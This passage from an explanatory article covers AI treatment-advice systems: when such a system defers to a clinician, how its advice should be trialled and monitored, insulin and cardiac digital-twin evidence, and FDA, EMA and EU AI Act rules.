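The AI can tell her doctor that usual care is probably not the best choice, but not which of the two alternatives is better. The doctor can then choose between them based on side effects, cost and the patient's preferences.

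Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested several versions on simulated patients with four possible treatments. Some patients had two treatments that tied for best, and the others had a single best treatment.

| Method | Average number of treatments recommended | Included at least one best treatment | Included every best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong policy that names one treatment | 1.00 | 96% | 35% |
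| Limits from a regression model | 1.62 | 97% | 92% |
| Limits from a random forest | 2.64 | 100% | 100% |
| Conformal method built on a weak policy | 3.45 | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that a method can get a perfect score by ruling out almost nothing. The regression model did much better, but it suited these simulated patients unusually well.

The team also used real records, although a true error rate can't be calculated from them. In data on 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, a stricter setting of the conformal method tended to rule out high hormone doses and keep the middle ones. A doctor could then choose the lowest remaining dose to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. In a second application, the policy advised on whether accident victims needed a massive blood transfusion and deferred 15% of 6,679 cases. The estimated survival rate was close to what clinicians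 had achieved without it, so there was no clear gain.

The value of a set of options also depends on how the doctor chooses from it. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues estimate this value in two ways, assuming the doctor picks either at random or as doctors did in the past. Their methods assume no hidden confounding, so the heart patient's ranges would have to be wider to allow for it, and usual care might then stay on the list.

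### Asking a clinician when the models disagree

Some newer systems decide at every step of a patient's treatment whether to ask for help. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a system that combines a digital twin with five networks that each estimate the long-term value of every treatment. The system asks an expert if the standard deviation of the five estimates for any treatment is more than about 20% of their average. Separate safety rules block treatments that conflict with a patient's vital signs or other drugs.

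The system asked for help at 13% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for four other learning methods. All five had a perfect safety score, partly because they shared the same safety rules, so we can't tell from the score whether asking helped. The patients were computer-generated, and the expert was a program. The result shows that the system can run quickly with few questions, but not that a clinician's answers would improve its choices. In a similar system from 2026, which also used data from ovarian cancer patients, a pre-trained outcome model stood in for the clinician. Such a model can't notice that a patient looks frail, which is the kind of knowledge that makes deferral worthwhile.

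### Blind spots, workload and trust

A system that asks for help only when its models disagree will miss the errors they share. One such error, which almost any doctor could have corrected, came from the pneumonia records, where asthma appeared to benefit patients.

The AI can also hand a case to someone who is just as uninformed. If a patient is over 85 with failing kidneys, and no such patient in the records was ever on the new plan, the interval will be wide and the AI will defer. But her doctor has no experience of such patients on the plan either, since the records came from similar doctors. The right person to ask depends on why the interval is wide. Her doctor can help if the records leave out something a doctor can see at the bedside. If hardly anyone like her has tried the plan, a specialist centre or a trial would be more useful, and until then usual care may be the safest default.

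Doctors also have limited time. On a ward with 30 patients and one decision per patient an hour, asking at 13% of steps would produce about 94 questions a day. Staff who already mute sepsis alarms might start approving whatever the AI suggests. A tired doctor makes more mistakes, so L_person(x) rises with each additional case the router sends her. If she has time for only ten cases, the router should send the ten in which she is likely to improve most on the AI's choice, which may not be those with the widest intervals.

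Many medical AIs only advise, and the doctor makes every decision. Deferring then means letting her decide without a recommendation. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, study when to show people extra information such as a model's prediction. They define its value as:

value of showing it = person's expected error without it − person's expected error with it

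If a doctor gets 20% of a certain type of case wrong without the AI's advice and 12% wrong with it, the AI should advise her. If the advice would raise her error rate from 5% to 8%, the AI should stay silent, however confident it is. When the budget for advice is limited, the best policy is to give it where it reduces errors most.

In two user studies, people did at least as well with a program choosing when to show them predictions as they did choosing for themselves, though the benefit varied between tasks. The results also suggest that people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

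If a doctor knows that the AI holds back when it is unsure, she may check its remaining recommendations less carefully. Suppose it makes 60 recommendations, 6 of them wrong. If she used to catch 3 of those errors and now catches 1, deferral has added two mistakes in the cases that were supposed to be safe. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) notes that learning to defer treats the human as a fixed decision-maker who does not learn. Standard methods therefore can't anticipate that she will check less carefully.

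### When waiting is also a decision

When the AI defers a decision, the patient still gets some kind of care while she waits. Suppose the heart patient becomes short of breath on a Saturday night. The AI's choice would give her an 85% chance of recovering, and her doctor's would give her 95% if the doctor could act immediately. But the doctor is away until Monday, and the delay would lower that chance to 75%. Leaving the doctor a message would be worse than acting on the AI's choice, and sending the patient to an emergency department could be better than either.

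*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) includes this timing in the decision by comparing the expected long-term outcome of handing over now with that of handing over one step later. The method defers now if waiting would bring no improvement. This helps with a patient who is slowly getting worse, since the AI can call for help before its uncertainty becomes severe. But the comparison depends on a simulator's forecast of the delay's effects, and that forecast can be wrong too. A hospital should therefore agree on a default action for emergencies in advance, so that nobody has to wait for either the AI or the doctor.

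### When no expert is available

If the assistant declines to answer, the decision goes back to the user, who asked because she was unsure. Someone who asks a chatbot at midnight whether to change her heart drugs may have no doctor to ask until morning, and someone who asks whether to leave her job may have no expert to ask at all. If a user would choose badly 40% of the time alone and 25% of the time with the assistant's help, declining to answer would be the worse option, even though the assistant's error rate is high.

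Jesson and colleagues list alternatives to consulting an expert, including giving a safe default treatment and gathering more information. An assistant can do both. It can also rule out the worst options, as a set-valued policy does. For example, it can tell the heart patient not to stop all her tablets at once while leaving open whether she should eventually switch.

A step she can undo is usually a good default. The heart patient could stay on her current drugs, weigh herself every morning and write down any swelling or breathlessness. The person thinking of leaving her job could ask about unpaid leave or shorter hours before she resigns. These steps limit the damage if the simulated future is wrong, and they produce real observations that may settle the question.

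The assistant can also ask for missing facts. *Active Feature Acquisition for Personalised Treatment Assignment* develops methods for choosing which medical tests to order for each person before choosing a treatment, since tests take time and money. A question is worth asking if the answer could change the advice. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how well the patient's kidneys work, and estimates the new plan's gain at between −3 and +15 points. If a recent blood test would change that estimate to between +3 and +14 for healthy kidneys, or between −12 and −1 for failing ones, the assistant should ask for the result before saying anything about the plan.

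Finally, it can refer her to someone better placed to help. The assistant should say whom to contact and how soon, which symptoms mean she should call an ambulance instead, and why it is holding back, for instance because it doesn't know her kidney function. "Talk to your doctor" is too vague to count as a handover. The assistant can also put her weights, symptoms and questions into a short note for the appointment. If the first appointment is three weeks away, she also needs to know what to do until then.

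## What has to be tried on people, and watched afterwards?

To find out whether the AI's advice helps heart patients, hospitals have to use it for some patients and not for others. In a randomised trial, hospitals choose at random which patients' doctors see the AI's recommendations.

Such a trial tests the simulator, the habit of picking the best-looking plan, the wording of the advice, the doctor's response and the patient's willingness to follow the plan together. If more of the advised patients are well after a year, using the system helped on average, even if its percentages were wrong. If there is no difference, the trial doesn't show which part failed. Neither result shows how a particular patient would have done in the other group, or how many people the advice harmed.

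### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a share p₁ of patients do well in one group and p₂ in the other. The number needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% *power*, which means the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Telling 78% from 70% takes about 470 patients per group, while telling 71% from 70% takes about 33,000. One point is roughly what remained of the new plan's lead after the correction for the optimizer's curse.

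These figures are for a trial that puts everyone in one group on the new plan. A trial of the AI needs more patients, because its advice won't change everyone's care. If it recommends the new plan to 40% of patients and three quarters of those switch, care changes for only 30%. If switching raises those patients' chance of doing well by eight percentage points, the groups differ by 2.4 points, and the trial needs about 5,600 patients per group.

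A better design runs the AI silently on everyone and randomises only the patients for whom it recommends a switch. The expected difference is then six points, and detecting it takes about 860 patients per group. The hospitals would have to screen about 4,300 people to find them, compared with 11,200 in the first design.

In a trial that randomises individual patients, a doctor who sees the AI's advice for one patient may treat the next one differently, even if that patient is in the group without advice. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this, but patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. With 50 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.02 between patients in the same hospital, the trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as many patients as one that randomises individuals, or about 34 hospitals per group.

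### Four stages

A hospital shouldn't start with a large trial, because smaller steps can expose many faults first.

1. The AI runs silently, recording recommendations that nobody sees. Developers can check its calibration under usual care, whether test results reach it in time, and how often it disagrees with doctors. They can't measure what its advice would do.
2. A few doctors see the advice and have to approve every change. This shows whether they understand it and whether they ever reject it. Common, fast harms should also appear. But if 50 patients go through this stage without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.
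3. Chance decides which patients or hospitals get the advice, and researchers compare the outcomes.
4. More hospitals adopt the system and keep monitoring it, because their patients and records may differ from those in the trial, as they did for the Epic Sepsis Model.

### Insulin: from virtual people to real ones

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. In automated delivery, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in place of animal trials of these algorithms. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the simulator has 300 virtual people (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and also simulates errors in the sensor and pump.

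*Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, reports that the simulator could run a day of treatment in under two seconds. The review warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people. It says the simulator is for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. One reason for caution, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, is that in the 2008 and 2013 versions a meal had the same effect on glucose at breakfast as at dinner, whereas real people's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. A 2017 version added this variation.

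Trials on people were therefore still needed. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports a trial of Control-IQ, an automated insulin system, in 168 people aged 14 or over. After six months, those using it spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61%, a gain of almost two and a half hours a day. The control group, who had a pump and a sensor without the automation, stayed at 59%.

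The improvement also appeared in ordinary use. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed more than 9,000 users and found a rise of over ten points that appeared within two weeks and lasted all year. The study had no control group and included only people with 12 consecutive months of use, so it left out anyone who gave up early. The randomised trial makes it much easier to believe that the system caused the improvement.

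Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery*, then tested individual digital twins in 72 people who already used automated delivery. Every two weeks, the program used each person's twin to retune their system's settings. People could also replay past days on their twin to see what a different decision would have done. Two groups each tried the twin program and, in a separate period, ordinary graphs and statistics, in opposite orders. The twin program raised time in range from 72% to 77%, or about 70 minutes a day, while the graphs and statistics added nothing.

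In UVA School of Medicine's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026), Kovatchev says that a twin lets people ask "What if?" without consequences, which is true until somebody acts on the answer. We can't tell from the trial how much people gained from asking, because the program was retuning their systems during the same months.

Results are more mixed for software that advises people or adjusts their prescribed doses:

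- In *A digital twin enhanced decision support system*, a four-week trial, people whose dose calculator used a simulation had a 7% increase in time in range compared with the control group, and less than a third of its rate of low glucose.
- *Utility and precision evidence of technology* describes two earlier trials. One, with 80 people, found no significant benefit. In the other, with 122, the software did no worse than doctors who adjusted the doses intensively.

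Few trials have tested an AI that searches a simulator for the best action, as the heart patient's AI does. *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* reports one in people with type 2 diabetes. The program searched a digital twin of each person for the most promising daily advice on behaviour, then sent it by text message. Ten people got the messages and nine did not. Those who got them tended to walk more and keep closer to their diets, but 19 people are too few to show whether the advice caused this.

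Policies trained by reinforcement learning have also been used with people where a bad suggestion does little harm. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a large randomised trial of one that encourages exercise. Policies that learn from old records how to choose drugs are less ready for use. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a system that picks treatments for a stomach infection, and states that nobody should yet use the system to decide the care of new patients.

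### Why insulin is the favourable case

In the four-week trial, the simulator's forecasts an hour ahead were off by an average of 19%, and its longer forecasts were off by more. It could still be useful despite these errors because a person sees the real glucose level soon after each dose and can eat something or take more insulin. A sensor that reads every five minutes produces 288 measurements a day, whereas the heart patient's simulator gets one result a year, when it may be too late to change the plan.

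Diabetes also allows something close to a comparison of one person's futures. A patient can eat the same breakfast on twenty mornings, choose randomly between two doses each time, and compare the results. This works because a dose wears off within hours and the situation recurs. The same method can't compare treatments over a year of heart failure, because the patient can't repeat that year.

Even here, a simulator that has learned only from records can mislead. People take insulin when they eat, so glucose often rises after a dose, and a model could wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* therefore tests whether neural-network twins respond plausibly to added insulin and carbohydrate before anyone uses them to compare doses. Time in range is also only a stand-in for patients' long-term goal of avoiding damage to their eyes, kidneys and heart.

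### Heart models that guide surgery

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) beat fast and irregularly. Doctors can treat it by *ablation*, which destroys small areas of tissue, usually around the veins that enter the heart from the lungs. A South Korean team added a simulation of each patient's atrium to find other spots that seemed to keep the fibrillation going. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2025), the team randomised 304 patients at four centres. After 18 months, 77.9% of the simulation group were free of arrhythmia, compared with 59.5% of those who had only the standard procedure. Complication rates and procedure times were similar.

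This is much stronger evidence than accuracy on old scans, but the benefit may be smaller than it looks. The simulation found extra spots to treat in only 43.2% of its group. If the others got the same care as the control group, the whole 18-point difference came from that 43.2%, who must have gained about 43 points. But those patients could have gained at most 40.5 points if they would otherwise have done as well as the control group. Either they would have done unusually badly without the extra ablation, or chance exaggerated the result. At the lower end of the trial's confidence interval, the benefit is about six points overall, or 13 for the patients who had extra tissue treated.

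Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* reports a smaller study of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm that can follow a heart attack. Doctors used digital twins to plan ablations for ten patients. Two had a brief episode while healing, and all ten were free of arrhythmia more than a year later. The university compares this with a usual success rate of 60%.

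If the true success rate were 60%, ten successes out of ten would happen about six times in a thousand, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But without a control group, the study can't rule out that the patients were easier to treat than average, or the doctors more skilled. Ten out of ten is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026) rightly describes the evidence as limited to a small study at one centre.

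Another heart simulation, already in routine use, calculates from a CT scan how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. *Digital twins for cardiac electrophysiology* reports that researchers have checked it against measurements inside the arteries and in randomised trials, and that the FDA has cleared it. Doctors can measure the simulated quantity in the same patient on the same day, a check that the heart patient's AI lacks.

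### Watching a system that changes its own results

Once doctors act on the AI's advice, its accuracy alone can't show whether it helps, since a model can become more accurate by doing harm. Hospitals need several kinds of monitoring, because each misses something:

| What the hospital does | What this can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds advice for a random share of patients | Whether the advice still helps on average | Harm to a small group |
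| Audits a random sample of accepted recommendations | Wrong inputs, impossible simulations, approval without checking | Errors that the auditors share |
| Logs the simulated outcome of the action taken and scores it later | Inflated predictions, loss of calibration | Whether another action would have been better |
| Records which version gave each recommendation | An update that made results worse | Faults that every version has |
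| Sets stopping rules in advance | Large or sudden harm | Small or delayed harm |

The group without advice is the most informative, but it has to be large. If a network of hospitals treats 10,000 such patients a year and withholds the advice from 10% of them, it has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit or harm of about four percentage points within the year. With 1,000 patients, the difference would have to be about 13 points. Withholding the advice is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the advice helps. If strong evidence shows that it does, the network could compare two versions of the system instead.

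Audits should pick cases at random, because staff can only report the mistakes they notice. Some auditors should choose a plan before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't sway them. If auditors find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3%.

The log has to store every simulated outcome before anyone knows the real one. Suppose 400 patients switch to the new plan with an average predicted success rate of 78%, and 71% do well. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. It may come from the optimizer's curse, a different kind of patient or people abandoning the plan, and developers can use the log to start looking for the cause. When a doctor rejects the advice, the hospital can score the prediction for usual care instead.

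A trial's result applies only to the version of the system it tested. Some systems change constantly, like the insulin program that retuned its settings every two weeks. A trial of such a system also tests the procedure for updating it, so a new procedure needs new evidence.

A twin can also go wrong even if no new version is released. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* (Vallée, 2026) explains that small errors can build up as a twin takes in new data. The twin then matches the patient less closely, though it stays internally consistent and its short-term forecasts may still look good. Vallée recommends testing how it performs with missing data and less frequent measurements. For the heart patient, developers could delete half of her recorded weights and see whether the recommended plan changes.

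A stopping rule specifies what result would suspend the advice and who decides. Without one, a hospital that has paid for the system can keep putting off the decision by asking for more data. But if staff test for a difference ten times at the usual 5% level, they have about a 19% chance of a false alarm even when the advice makes no difference. Statisticians reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each test. The rule should also cover patients already on the new plan, because suspending the AI doesn't by itself justify abruptly changing their drugs.

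### What regulators require

The FDA regulates some medical software as devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance from 29 January, explains which programs US law exempts. A program has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and continuous glucose readings.
- It works with medical information about the patient or from accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines.
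- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
- The professional can review the basis for its advice and need not rely mainly on the program.

The liver-cancer system MeWM uses CT scans and insulin twins use continuous glucose data, so neither would be exempt. An AI that ranks the heart patient's ten plans using her diagnosis, age and blood tests might be exempt if it shows her doctor enough of its reasoning. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data, the validation results and any information missing for the patient. A doctor could review all of this and still be unable to check the 78% figure.

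FDA guidance is more lenient on long forecasts than on short ones. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules for certain programs that estimate a patient's future cardiovascular risk for a doctor to consider. The rules do apply if the same program predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA reasons that doctors have too little time to review advice in an emergency. But next-day forecasts are far easier to check against outcomes than one-year forecasts, so the simulator with weaker evidence could get less scrutiny.

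Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued an earlier version on 6 January without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

Drug companies have a separate guideline for simulations. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) was adopted in the EU on 23 January, and the US version, the FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), followed in June. Under the guideline, a company assesses how much a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Together these give the *model risk*, which determines how thoroughly the company must test the model. The guideline encourages external validation and says it can be essential.

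It doesn't cover a doctor's choice for one patient, but the same questions are useful there. If the simulation is the only evidence for the heart patient's new plan, its influence is high. A wrong choice could kill her, so the model risk is high too. A good trial of the plan would reduce the simulation's influence, and the AI would then need less testing for that decision. A separate 2023 FDA guidance applies similar ideas to simulations used in medical device applications. It covers models built from physics or physiology, but not those that have only learned patterns from data.

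The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU device law. Its developer must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and monitor the system after sale. These duties would produce much of the data in the table above, but the Act doesn't require a randomly assigned group that gets no advice.

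### Advice that no device rule covers

The FDA's exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a program that gives patients treatment advice can count as a device. Whether it does depends largely on what the company offers it for. The FDA may therefore treat an app sold for choosing heart drugs differently from a general chatbot, even if both tell the heart patient to switch. The FDA also leaves low-risk wellness products alone, a policy it kept in January, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026).

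Advice about leaving a job or a marriage isn't medical, so medical device rules don't require a trial of it, but a company could still run one. It could ask users who want advice about leaving a job to take part, then randomly decide for each user whether the assistant recommends a choice or only helps compare the options. Six months later, it would ask them what they did, how they are living and whether they regret their decision.
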